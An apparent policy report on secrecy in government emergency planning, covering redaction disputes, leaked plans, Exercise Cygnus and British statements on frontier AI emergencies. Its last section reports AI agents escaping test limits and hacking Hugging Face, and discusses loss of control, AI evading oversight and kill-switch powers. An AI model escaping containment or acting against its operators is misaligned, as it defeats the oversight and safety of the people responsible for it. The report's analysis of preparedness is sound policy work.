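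The committee and the government had to work out who would decide what. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* (2026) of 10 February sets out the steps:

1. The government agrees with the Metropolitan Police on how to release papers without harming police investigations.
2. The government decides which papers the motion covers.
3. The government picks out those it thinks it cannot release because of national security or international relations.
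4. The committee reads these and decides whether to withhold or release the material.

At first it was unclear whether ministers could overrule the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC). The committee argued that the Commons had meant it to make the final decision, and officials conceded this in writing. According to the ISC's *Press Notice* (2026) of 26 February, neither the prime minister nor anyone else in government can overrule its decision to publish material that ministers have referred to it. The committee considered its first document on 5 March and directed that one proposed redaction be made, it announced six days later. The humble address had therefore given a group of parliamentarians the final say over security redactions, a power they do not ordinarily have.

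The government still controlled what the ISC saw. Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026), the record of an urgent question on 19 May, says the government had referred more than 300 documents by then. But ministers had said in April that they could not publish the names of junior officials, personal information or legally privileged information, none of which falls under the exception for security and international relations (Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson Humble Address* (2026)). In the June debate an MP demanded to know who had decided not to show certain material to the ISC. Thomas-Symonds replied that it had been "an official-led process" and that the government had been entitled to act as it did.

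Even some of the correspondence about the procedure stayed private. Thomas-Symonds acknowledged in a written answer of 19 March that the head of the Cabinet Office had written to the committee on 3 March, and said there were no plans to publish the letter (Parallel Parliament, *Lord Mandelson*, 2026).

MPs could copy this wording in a motion about an emergency plan. The ISC would then read the passages that ministers wanted to withhold and could publish those that did no harm. It could do this even if the plan had nothing to do with intelligence, as was true of many of the papers about an ambassador's appointment. It is less certain that its nine members, who have other duties, could judge a long technical plan. In February the committee was already asking how many documents to expect, so that it could find the staff to deal with them.

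Other committees see less. In April 2025 the Cabinet Office refused to give the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy even the agendas of the National Security Council, the group of senior ministers whose work the committee examines. Oppong-Asare explained that the convention protecting Cabinet discussions also applied to select committees (Parallel Parliament's *National Security Council* (2025)). The public cannot easily find out how much secret material committees receive. When an MP asked in 2021 how often the Commons business committee had seen top secret papers, a minister answered that the frequency of such sharing "can itself be sensitive" (Parallel Parliament's *Investment Security Unit* (2021)).

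Ministers can also brief selected politicians "on Privy Council terms", which means the politicians promise not to repeat what they learn. The Privy Council is a body of advisers to the monarch that includes most senior politicians, and its members swear to keep its business secret. Gove offered to let Privy Counsellors read the full Yellowhammer document in person, including paragraph 15. A reader who thought the redaction unjustified could have told colleagues so, but could not have explained why.

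These briefings happen only if the government wants them to. In January 2026 an opposition MP complained that ministers had offered to brief him and a colleague, on Privy Council terms, about a bill with national security implications, and then cancelled at the last minute. The deputy speaker told him that discussions between the front benches were not a matter for her.

### Canada and Germany

Canada's House of Commons resolved a similar dispute over security with a similar compromise. In December 2009 it ordered the government to produce uncensored documents about prisoners whom Canadian soldiers had handed over to the Afghan authorities, some of whom had allegedly been tortured. The minority government released heavily redacted copies, citing national security. On 27 April 2010 the Speaker, Peter Milliken, ruled that the House was entitled to order the documents, with no exception for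 national security. But he first gave the parties two weeks to find a way for MPs to examine them without harming the country's security.

Most of the parties then agreed that a small group of MPs, sworn to secrecy, would read the documents, and that a panel of senior former judges would decide how to release the relevant information safely. The New Democratic Party refused to take part. In June 2011, 18 months after the original order, the government published about 4,000 pages. Milliken's ruling confirmed the House's power to demand the documents, but MPs still had to bargain over how to use it. An emergency might be over long before such a bargain produced any documents.

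German law puts more of the burden on the government when a member asks a question. The Federal Constitutional Court has held that members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, have a constitutional right to ask the government questions, and that the government must in principle answer. If it refuses, it has to give reasons specific enough for the Bundestag to judge whether the refusal is justified. In 2009 the court found that the government had broken this rule by appealing to secrecy only in general terms when members asked whether the intelligence services had been collecting information about them. Members can take a refusal to the court, whereas a British MP can complain only to the House or the prime minister.

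The German government can also give a classified answer by depositing the text in a secure office in the Bundestag, where members may read it but may not repeat it outside. Ministers can therefore answer a question about a secret plan without publishing the plan. Under the German rule, a minister who described a pandemic plan only as "internal and operational" would probably have to explain what harm disclosure would do and why members could not at least read the plan in the secure office.

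## What happened when secret plans came out, and what did secrecy cost?

Disclosure seems to have done little harm to most contingency plans that came out against a government's wishes. The main exceptions are plans that depend on a hidden place, such as a bunker, which may be useless once outsiders know where it is. The harm from secrecy is harder to trace. The best evidence comes from Exercise Cygnus, a British rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. The government withheld the report on the exercise until October 2020, seven months after the first Covid-19 restrictions began.

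### Plans that depended on a hidden place

On 16 February 1963, four members of the Committee of 100, a British group opposed to nuclear weapons, drove from London to Reading to meet a contact who claimed to know of a secret bunker nearby. They found it in fields near the village of Warren Row, broke into its boiler house and saw stairs leading down to offices. It was Regional Seat of Government 6, part of a network of bunkers from which officials would run the country after a nuclear attack. Within two weeks, four men returned with gloves, film and drawing materials. They picked the locks, traced maps, photographed papers and took a suitcase full of material. Four of the people involved eventually told their story to Carroll (2010) in *Danger! Official Secret*.

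The group called itself the Spies for Peace and posted 3,000 copies of a pamphlet on 10 April. The pamphlet named the sites of several of the 12 regional seats, listed names and telephone numbers, and described military exercises in which a nuclear attack reduced the country to chaos, according to Peace News. That Easter, some people on an annual anti-nuclear march left the route to protest outside the bunker.

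A government official told the *Daily Express* that the pamphlet "could be of value to spies". A newspaper story of the time, *U.K. Security Scare*, reported that the home secretary, Henry Brooke, called it undoubtedly a breach of the Official Secrets Act and expressed the government's "deep concern". A week later the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, condemned the breach in the Commons as serious but said that the information disclosed was "not seriously damaging to the national interest".

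In answers recorded in Hansard (1963), Macmillan said that the existence of the regional headquarters had "long been widely known", but that the government had kept their locations and organisation secret. He thought the information came from papers issued for a NATO exercise the previous September, in which about 4,000 people had taken part. He said the government could not protect an exercise of that size as closely as it protected secret weapons.

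But Charles Loughlin, a Labour MP, complained that the home secretary, in answer to a question, had recently denied that the regional seats existed. Macmillan did not respond to this point. If Loughlin was right, the government had denied something that thousands of people knew to be true.

The government also kept in force its D notices, which were official requests to editors not to publish certain defence information. Harold Wilson, the leader of the opposition, pointed out that Prague Radio had already broadcast everything in the pamphlet, and his colleague George Brown objected that the notices now hid from the British public what every foreign government knew. Macmillan replied that the notices covered many other details, such as communications systems, and that a leak did not oblige him to publish the rest. This was a reasonable defence of the remaining secrets, but not of asking editors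 to suppress the pamphlet itself. By then the Metropolitan Police had impounded 16 copies, and Brooke thought several thousand were probably in circulation, according to Hansard (1963).

The authorities never charged any of the Spies for Peace. Carroll concludes that they revealed little more than was already public and mainly increased mistrust of politicians. Readers learned that the government had prepared shelters for officials while most people would have none. Gilbert Longden, a Conservative MP, told Macmillan that publishing more about civil defence might improve morale, because some people wrongly believed that the government had plans only "for a few at the top".

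Only a nuclear war could have fully tested whether the disclosure did military harm. An enemy that knew where a bunker was could aim a missile at it, and the government could not easily move the bunker.

The United States gave up a much larger bunker after a newspaper revealed it. The government had built it under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia, between the late 1950s and the early 1960s so that Congress could keep working after a nuclear attack. On 31 May 1992 the *Washington Post* published an article by Ted Gup describing the bunker and its location. The government then began to close the site and ended its arrangement with the hotel in 1995. Visitors can now tour the bunker.

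This is the best-documented loss from disclosure. The bunker had relied on secrecy for much of its protection, so the government lost an expensive building when it was exposed. But by 1992 the bunker probably wasn't a realistic way to save Congress from a surprise attack. When the government planned it, members of Congress might have had hours of warning while Soviet bombers crossed the Arctic. A missile could arrive in about half an hour, and the hotel was several hours from Washington by road.

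### Plans that depended on organisation

Most contingency plans are mainly arrangements between people, and three British disclosures suggest that these survive publicity better. In May 2015 the Bank of England's head of press accidentally sent the *Guardian* an internal email about Project Bookend, a confidential study of the economic risks if Britain voted to leave the European Union. The email also suggested how staff could avoid revealing the project if journalists asked. The Bank confirmed that it was doing the work but released no findings.

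News of the study, like news of a plan to leave the euro, could have led people to move their money, but there is no sign that it did. The government had already promised a referendum, so investors would have expected the Bank to study both possible results. The most embarrassing part of the email was arguably the advice on how to deflect questions, which the Bank would not have needed if it had announced the study.

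Operation Temperer was a plan to put up to about 5,000 soldiers on British streets to support the police after a major terrorist attack. It became public in July 2015, when the *Mail on Sunday* reported on minutes that police chiefs had put online by mistake. Critics could now object to the use of troops at home, and a terrorist could learn roughly how many to expect. Prime Minister Theresa May still activated the plan in May 2017, after a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and named it in a televised statement. Soldiers took over guard duties at key sites so that more armed police could go on patrol. The government used the plan again that September, after a bomb partly exploded on a London Underground train.

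May also explained how the plan worked, presumably because the troops were there partly to reassure people. Early disclosure of a plan's outline does less harm if the government expects to announce the plan anyway on the day it takes effect. The government still has reason to conceal which sites the soldiers would guard and how quickly they could arrive.

In November 2022 the *Guardian* reported on leaked documents about Programme Yarrow, the government's planning for a national power failure lasting up to a week. The documents described severe disruption to transport, food, water and communications. Officials had begun the programme in 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine, which weakened any inference that ministers expected a blackout that winter. Readers might still have drawn that inference, because many people already feared winter shortages caused by the war. The power failure did not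 happen, and the government has since described the same risk in its public register.

The planning assumptions for a no-deal Brexit, Operation Yellowhammer, were similar in that they mostly described disruption rather than anything an enemy could attack.

A government can also repair a plan that depends on organisation more cheaply than a bunker. It can change a telephone number or a password in an afternoon and assign a task to a different department. But such a plan may still contain a few details that work only while they are secret, such as the verification methods in the American procedure for shutting down mobile networks, or the location of emergency fuel. Leaking those details would do more damage than leaking the plan's name and purpose.

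### Why the absence of harm proves less than it seems

These cases are not a random sample of secret plans, because they include only plans that came out, and plans seen by many people are more likely to come out. Thousands of people took part in the exercise that preceded the Spies for Peace affair, and police chiefs' discussion of Temperer was recorded in ordinary minutes. A plan known to only 20 officials may never leak, but might do far more harm if it did.

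Governments also have reasons to misstate the harm. They may exaggerate it before a disclosure to discourage publication, and minimize it afterwards because a serious loss would reflect badly on them. Macmillan said the pamphlet's contents were not seriously damaging at a time when the opposition was accusing him of weak security. If the Soviet Union had changed its targets after reading the pamphlet, Britain might not have found out, or might have kept the discovery secret.

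Most of the emergencies never happened, so nobody had occasion to exploit what they had learned about the plans. Temperer is an exception, but it was an easy test because the Manchester bomber had carried out his attack before the soldiers arrived and had no need to work around the plan. The cases are therefore reasonable evidence that outsiders can know of a plan and its general shape without much visible harm, but weak evidence about what would happen if a government published the full text.

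### What Exercise Cygnus found

Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, ran Exercise Cygnus for the Department of Health from 18 to 20 October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the devolved administrations, the health services, eight local resilience forums and six prisons. They worked from their usual places where possible, communicated by phone and email, and held four simulated COBR meetings, some chaired by ministers. The exercise was set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. In this scenario, the government had ordered a vaccine, but it was not yet available.

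Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), completed in 2017, praised the structures for commanding the response but found that the country's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Nobody had an overview of all the plans. The 2011 national strategy referred to organisations that no longer existed. Some bodies had no written plans and relied on what staff remembered from the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and those staff were leaving.

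The agency identified 22 detailed lessons and grouped them under four headings. It recommended a "concept of operations" describing what each organisation would do, and a review of the laws the government might need to relax. It also wanted research into how the public would react to measures such as mass burials, because participants had relied on unsupported assumptions. It found too little capacity to move staff and resources to where demand was greatest. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could look after them.

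The Department of Health shared the Cygnus report with everyone who had taken part and gave local partners the main text, without its annexes, through a restricted website. It published neither version. Cygnus was a shallow secret, since council minutes and a health service board paper mentioned it but the public could not read its findings.

### Five months from leak to publication

When Covid-19 reached Britain, journalists and doctors began asking for the report. The department refused one freedom-of-information request, saying its release would "prohibitively impact" ministers' ability to discuss policy with officials and outside experts, according to The BMJ (2020). Moosa Qureshi, a hospital doctor, made another request on 20 April 2020. According to the campaign website Cygnus Reports, the department first cited section 12 of the Freedom of Information Act, which applies when finding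 the information would cost too much, and later section 35, which covers the development of policy.

On 28 April the *Sun* described the report's findings from a leaked copy. The next day the chair of a Commons committee asked Michael Gove, a Cabinet Office minister, to confirm that the report existed. Gove said it did and that he had read it. He thought he might be able to let the committee see it in private or give them a redacted version. On 7 May the *Guardian* put the report online with personal details removed. BreakingNews.ie's *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals* (2020) gave the report's length as 57 pages.

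A week later, officials sent the health secretary, Matt Hancock, confidential advice on what to do. The Covid-19 Inquiry later published it, so outsiders can see what harm the government expected. Dodds (2020), in *Future Handling of the Report into Exercise Cygnus*, described four risks:

1. Ministers and officials needed privacy to discuss weaknesses and decide how to fix them, and some of that work was unfinished.
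2. People might confuse the extreme measures tested in Cygnus with the government's plans for Covid-19, which could alarm them and hamper the response.
3. Publication would increase pressure to release the results of other exercises, including some about deliberate attacks, and participants in future exercises might be less candid.
4. The government would face bad publicity. Dodds noted that this was not a legitimate ground for refusing a freedom-of-information request, although ministers could consider it if they were thinking of disclosing more than the law required.

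Dodds nevertheless recommended publishing the whole report, including its annexes. Government lawyers put the department's chance of losing at 50% to 70% if the dispute went through the freedom-of-information appeals process. The leak had weakened the argument for privacy, and officials could explain the differences between influenza and Covid-19. The chief medical officer was prepared to say, if asked, that he was open to publication or in favour of it. Gove was also content, provided publication did not make future exercises less effective.

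The attached draft letter to the prime minister asked colleagues to reply by 22 May. Hancock (2020) announced publication on 20 October, more than five months after the *Guardian* had posted its copy. Qureshi had meanwhile applied for judicial review, in which a court examines whether the government has acted lawfully. When asked about the delay, the department said it had been cautious because publication might have harmed the pandemic response (Parallel Parliament). It did not mention any harm from the leaked version, which had been public for months.

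The third risk proved the most realistic, since the campaigners did ask for more. According to Leigh Day's *Campaign to have Cygnus report published is successful* (2020), the department told them that it held no further information about Cygnus, and they withdrew their court case in November 2020. Churchill, a health minister, said in an answer on 18 November that the published document was the complete report of the exercise (*Exercise Cygnus*, 2020). A month later, the *Daily Telegraph* published a document showing that the department had received a paper from NHS England in 2017 on "population triage", or how to decide which patients to treat when there is not enough care for everyone.

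Churchill's answer may have been accurate, because NHS England had written the paper after the exercise rather than as part of the report on it. But the campaigners gave up their case partly because they believed there was nothing else to find. The Information Commissioner eventually ordered the department to release two papers it had received from NHS England after Cygnus. One covered expanding hospital capacity and triage, and the other covered social care, according to Leigh Day's *Exercise Cygnus documents finally disclosed following ICO complaint*.

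The Commissioner did not always favour disclosure. In June 2021 she allowed Public Health England to withhold information about how organisations had responded to the findings, according to the ICO's summary, *Public Health England* (2021). Outsiders could now read the list of weaknesses but could not fully check what anyone had done about them.

The government had also rehearsed for other diseases. Cygnus Reports' *What should MPs ask Hancock about these exercises today?* complained that the government was withholding several more reports, including one on a coronavirus. That report covered Exercise Alice, a 2016 exercise on Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). It was arguably more relevant to Covid-19 than the Cygnus report, because Covid-19 is also caused by a coronavirus. Yet for most of 2020 the public argument was about Cygnus, whose name people knew.

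### Would earlier publication have helped?

The government maintained that it had learned from Cygnus. The Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* said that ministers had accepted all 22 recommendations and that work on each had gone forward. Dodds listed some real results. Officials had drafted a bill that became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act, planned how to bring back retired health workers and improved arrangements for excess deaths. But they had postponed other work in 2018 and 2019 because of "competing priorities", and they had not updated the 2011 strategy. The same advice to Hancock said that there were "no major gaps".

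The Covid-19 Inquiry was much more critical in its first report, published in July 2024. According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations, the Inquiry concluded that the government had failed to learn fully from past exercises and outbreaks. It also found that the 2011 strategy covered only influenza in any detail and put too little emphasis on preventing infections.

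The strongest evidence that secrecy mattered is that outsiders found a weakness soon after they saw the report. In April 2020 the *Sun* criticised Cygnus for not exploring contact tracing, which means finding and warning people an infected person has met. Dodds replied that tracing was not part of the response at the peak of an influenza pandemic. Four years later the Inquiry criticised the lack of attention to systems for testing, tracing and isolating people. But by April 2020 any journalist knew that contact tracing was important, and a reader in 2017 might have missed the gap, as the 950 participants seem to have done.

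Publication in 2017 would also have warned people who had no access to the report. A care home owner could have read that hospitals planned to send patients to care homes, and asked the council what staff and equipment would come with them. An MP could have asked each year how many of the 22 lessons the government had acted on. Officials would have found it harder to postpone the work quietly, although nobody can know whether they would have finished it before 2020.

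The 2011 strategy was public all along, which is a serious objection to blaming secrecy for these failures. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) applies the strategy's planning assumptions to the population of 2020. If half of 67 million people fell ill and 2.5% of those died, there would be up to 837,500 deaths. The strategy's stated aim was to cope with as many as 315,000 additional deaths in the first 15 weeks, but it contained too little about how to prevent them. Anyone could have read this in 2011 and objected, yet the government left the document unchanged for the next eight years.

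Publication therefore gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes, but they may not look for them while an emergency seems remote. Publication probably helps more when someone has to report on progress at fixed times. An exercise is also easier to criticise than a strategy, because it shows plans failing instead of describing how they should work.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body to oversee preparedness. It also recommended that governments publish a summary of the findings within three months of any civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six months, unless national security prevented it. Under that timetable, the public would have had the main findings of Cygnus by January 2017, six months before Public Health England completed its report.

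The Inquiry proposed an online archive of plans, guidance and exercise reports for everyone involved in preparing for emergencies, but it did not call for every emergency plan to be made public. The archive would have addressed the complaint in Cygnus that nobody could see how all the plans fitted together.

The government was more open about its next large rehearsal. Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, was Britain's largest ever pandemic simulation and involved every government department. Ministers described it to Parliament on 4 November, the day before live participation ended (UK Parliament, *Pandemic Preparedness*, 2025).

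### Plans that the people carrying them out have never seen

Secrecy can also keep a plan from the officials who will have to use it. Britain's War Book, which guided the country's move from peace to war, consisted of manuals for each department, with checklists, staff rosters and step-by-step instructions. Its planners assumed that it "could be operated by people who had no previous dealings with it". Ronald Wells, a Home Office civil servant who had sat on the committee preparing it since 1935, wrote in his memoirs that this assumption "proved to be fallacious" when war came in 1939.

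In *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, Mason (2026) uses these memoirs to argue that Britain should prepare officials and the public before it needs another War Book. He reports a second mistaken assumption, that ministers could manage the measures without deeply understanding how they depended on each other. Evacuating children from a city, for example, affects the railways, schools and food rationing where they arrive. A minister who first sees the plan on the day of the evacuation may not notice that another department needs the same trains.

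Wells is only one witness, and his memoirs are undated. The War Book also did much of what it was meant to do, since Mason credits it with giving Britain a detailed plan for the transition. According to Wells, too few officials knew the book, and the government could have solved this by training more of them without telling the public. But a high classification makes such training harder, because each person needs security clearance and somewhere safe to read the document. Training is harder still when the plan relies on councils and private companies.

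Cygnus found a similar problem in plans that were much less secret. Some organisations had written theirs only in the months before the exercise, so their staff had not trained with them. Others had plans missing. The report accepted that this would always be true of some plans when a pandemic began.

Britain stopped maintaining a War Book in 2004, and the government is now rebuilding it. Mason expects the work to be classified as secret or higher, but wants a public debate about its principles. In 1939 many people remembered the government using emergency powers during the First World War and against strikes in the 1920s, but hardly anyone today has comparable experience. Mason proposes that officials draft the key powers in secret, work out which of them need new legislation, and put as many of those as possible before Parliament in peacetime.

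If local people know about a plan, they can remember it when officials forget. In January 2025 Storm Éowyn cut off power to thousands of homes in and around Dunfermline, in Scotland. The former mining village of High Valleyfield had an almost ten-year-old resilience plan to open the community centre in an emergency. Graeme Downie, the local MP, said in a debate recorded in Hansard (2026) that the villagers knew about the plan but the council had "totally forgotten" it and did not know who had the keys. The villagers sorted it out themselves, but if only the council had known about the plan, nobody would have remembered it.

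### The Lords committee's case for publishing more

*Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a December 2021 report by a House of Lords committee on risk assessment and planning, criticised the secrecy of the government's risk planning. The committee argued for a presumption of publication, under which the government would have to justify withholding part of its classified risk assessment. It was partly concerned that businesses, charities and local organisations cannot prepare for risks that nobody has described to them.

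The government kept the full assessment classified but has since adopted much of this approach in its "transparent by default" policy. In 2025 the Cabinet Office also promised to publish a version of its Chronic Risks Analysis, a classified document on long-term dangers.

The government has applied this policy more to risks than to its plans for responding to them. A hospital manager can now read in the public register how severe a pandemic might be. But the government does not intend to publish its concept of operations for a pandemic, a document that Public Health England recommended after Cygnus so that organisations would understand each other's roles.

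## What do governments say about their plans for frontier AI emergencies?

In their main public statements of 2026, British and American officials describe preparing for frontier AI emergencies through research, model testing, cyber defences and advice to companies. They don't say whether their governments have a plan for such an emergency. China has gone a little further by mentioning AI in a published national emergency plan.

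Official responses fall into four groups. A government states a plan when it says it has decided who will do what in an AI emergency, even if it keeps the details secret. It states preparation when it describes work that would help in an emergency, such as testing models. It refuses to say when it openly declines to answer. Anything else counts as silence, including an answer about a different subject.

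A minister's failure to mention a plan is weak evidence that a secret one exists. The minister may have no plan or may be hiding one, or the official who drafted the answer may have known more about AI research than about emergencies. If the answer would be much the same in each case, readers can't tell from it which is true.

### British answers on loss of control

In February 2026 an MP asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) what mechanisms it had to coordinate preparedness across government for loss of control over AI. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister there, replied on 5 March that many experts took the possibility seriously. He said the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests AI models, was researching capabilities that could help a system evade human control, and how inclined models were to act against their operators' intentions.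 AISI was also supporting the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £27 million for research into making AI systems pursue the goals people give them. Narayan added that the government would legislate where there was evidence of serious gaps, according to Parallel Parliament.

The research counts as preparation, since it might prevent an emergency or help officials recognise one. But the MP had asked how departments coordinate, and Narayan said nothing about that. He did not name a committee, a lead department or an exercise, nor did he refuse to answer or claim that the information was sensitive.

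Secrecy probably does not explain this, because Narayan could have named at least one coordinating body that was already public. DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023. According to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026, it works with AISI to coordinate efforts to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control.

On the same day, Narayan answered a related question about the government's assessment of the risks from advanced AI. He wrote that the government would "remain vigilant and prepare for new AI risks", including very rapid progress, and again referred to AISI's research (Parallel Parliament). A minister had also pointed to that research in January, when peers asked about superintelligent AI (Westminster Brief).

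In a third answer, on 25 February, Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, mentioned DSIT's AI risk register. An MP had asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control. According to Parallel Parliament, Jarvis replied that the government keeps all the risks in the national register under review, but did not say whether the next one would include loss of control.

The government has committed to plan for every risk in the classified assessment behind the national register, but Jarvis did not extend that commitment to DSIT's register. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from his answer that a plan for loss of control exists. They could infer one if the national register listed loss of control, even if no minister mentioned a plan.

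The intelligence agencies have also volunteered a little information. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, spoke of future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but that people would expect MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be thinking about how to defend the country against such systems. "We're on the case," he added, according to the House of Lords Library briefing. Freedom-of-information law gives MI5's information absolute protection, so nobody could have forced him to disclose this.

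The government has also sought outside advice on how to respond. It commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to study emergency preparedness for loss of control, and RAND published its report in July 2025. The House of Lords Library lists its main recommendations:

- Governments and AI developers should agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it.
- Developers should establish protocols for escalating and containing an incident, and governments should consider making them report incidents.
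- Developers should prepare containment measures that they can use quickly and adapt to different situations.

An escalation protocol is a large part of a contingency plan because it sets out who tells whom and when. But RAND's report assigned much of this work to the developers. Ministers commissioned the report but may not have adopted its advice.

### The dispute over a "kill switch"

A government also needs legal powers to carry out a plan. In a September 2025 report on AI security incidents, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent British think tank, concluded that "the UK Government does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". It called the existing safeguards, which depend heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies, "imperfect and fragile". Both quotations appear in Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary published by the law firm Burges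 Salmon.

The Centre proposed a framework modelled on Britain's approach to biological threats. The government would collect information about threats from frontier AI, manage the known ones, rehearse its response with the leading AI companies, and have strong emergency powers. The Centre wanted a new law to let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models during a crisis. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. The Centre also asked the government to publish a national AI security strategy, which could serve as a public outline of its planning.

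Ministers could probably make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act if an AI system disabled the power grid, so the claim that they lack the necessary powers needs some qualification. But officials would have to draft the regulations during the incident, and the regulations would do little about computers in other countries. The Centre has a stronger case that ministers lack a ready-made power designed for AI emergencies.

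In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned. He called it "a necessary emergency kill switch" and said that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown".

The Cabinet Office rejected the call for a "kill switch". According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026), a government spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government pointed instead to companies' responsibility for safety, AISI's work and the bill's improvements to cyber security. Officials said they were still exploring whether the most significant risks called for "further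 targeted interventions".

The government has a good argument against a nationwide ban on access. If copies of a model were running in four countries, shutting down the British copy would leave three, any of which could still attack a British hospital over the internet. Britain could also no longer use the model for its own defence.

The argument is weaker against a narrower power. Suppose an AI agent running in a British data centre is attacking a water company. An order to disconnect a few machines might stop the attack without turning off AI in general. The operator would often disconnect them voluntarily, but a legal power would matter if it hesitated, perhaps because other customers used the same machines and might sue. The spokesperson's published comments do not address such a case.

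In February 2024, under an earlier British government, DSIT wrote in guidance for regulators that, however safe or autonomous a system was, it was "vital to be able to intervene in its operations and potentially interrupt them". Regulators and companies could do this without an order from a minister, so the guidance is compatible with rejecting the amendment. But it leaves open who would act if a company would not.

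Some campaigners have tried to answer the objection that a British off switch would not affect other countries. The House of Lords Library describes a proposal from the Centre for AI Safety, an American non-profit, for countries to agree on matching off switches for AI systems that escape human control. Such an agreement would work only if the countries with the most computing power joined it. The Centre also wants cloud companies to be legally liable for escaped systems running on their hardware, which would give them a reason to find these systems and shut them down.

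Ministers have neither claimed to have a dedicated shutdown power nor agreed to create one. So any government plan written in September 2026 would presumably have had to rely on cooperation from companies, the general emergency powers, or other laws not written with AI in mind.

### British statements after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 several of OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 4 September Dame Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the attack. By then he had become minister for AI, attended Cabinet, and held posts in both the Cabinet Office and the department responsible for science.

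In her letter, Onwurah asked how the government had assessed the incident's implications for Britain's approach to AI safety, and whether developers had to report such incidents. She also asked what ministers had discussed with the developers, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She requested a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

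None of these questions asked what the government would do if escaped agents attacked British computers. Narayan could have answered them all fully without saying whether there was a plan, so an MP who wants the government to acknowledge a plan has to ask about it directly.

Narayan came closer to the subject in a speech on 12 October, when he announced that the government was working with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, Tech.eu reported. He also promised that the government would "respond when things go wrong" and said that it had fixed more than a thousand potential weaknesses in its computer systems.

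This statement described preparation for the response itself, whereas Narayan's March answer had covered only research. It suggests that some of the arrangements were unfinished in October, though officials might have been revising an existing plan for cyberattacks rather than starting from nothing. Narayan was willing to announce this work while it was under way, even though governments may worry about what people will infer from planning for a new threat.

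According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, he also said that someone or something seemed likely to breach Britain's own defences. The government would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect services such as hospitals and utilities.

The speech also showed that British preparation depends partly on the United States. AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini, after the White House reversed a ban on British access to them. A month earlier, the *Financial Times* had reported that Anthropic had limited its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to vetted American organisations. Officials can write a general plan without testing the newest systems, but they will find it harder to judge how fast one could spread or how to contain it.

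### The prime minister's evidence

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee that AI was at a "tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human involvement, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV (2026).

Burnham based his warning on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

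According to its official page, the AI Security Institute (2026) letter is dated 29 November, and the prime minister's office published all four pages the next day. Its assessment was alarming, but the government did not hold it back for months, as an earlier government had done with the report on Exercise Cygnus. The directors may have written the letter with publication in mind, so its release does not show that all such advice could be public.

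Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, its purpose is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". The announcement did not mention emergency planning, though that purpose is broad enough to include it. Ministers would normally meet in COBR during a crisis, but the new committee could settle matters beforehand, such as which department would lead and whether to seek new powers. The public might not hear about these decisions, because governments treat Cabinet committee papers as confidential.

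Burnham also proposed four "guardrails" that he hoped the G20 countries would agree to in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI from people who would misuse it. He acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

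The first guardrail resembles what Lord Clement-Jones wanted, but a developer could satisfy it by building a way to stop its own system. The announcement does not say whether a British minister could order the developer to stop the system.

In late November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and some of its services went offline. Burnham told the committee that the attackers had used AI tools, though the authorities did not yet know who they were. He ordered an investigation into the cause, a review of the lessons for other departments, and a rapid check of cyber defences across government.

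The announcement treats the attack as a cyber incident that AI made faster or more effective. These measures suit misuse but would not be enough against a system acting on its own.

The incident also exposed a gap in the government's bill. The bill would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it did not yet cover government services. Ministers promised an amendment committing them to review whether it should. They also said they would publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

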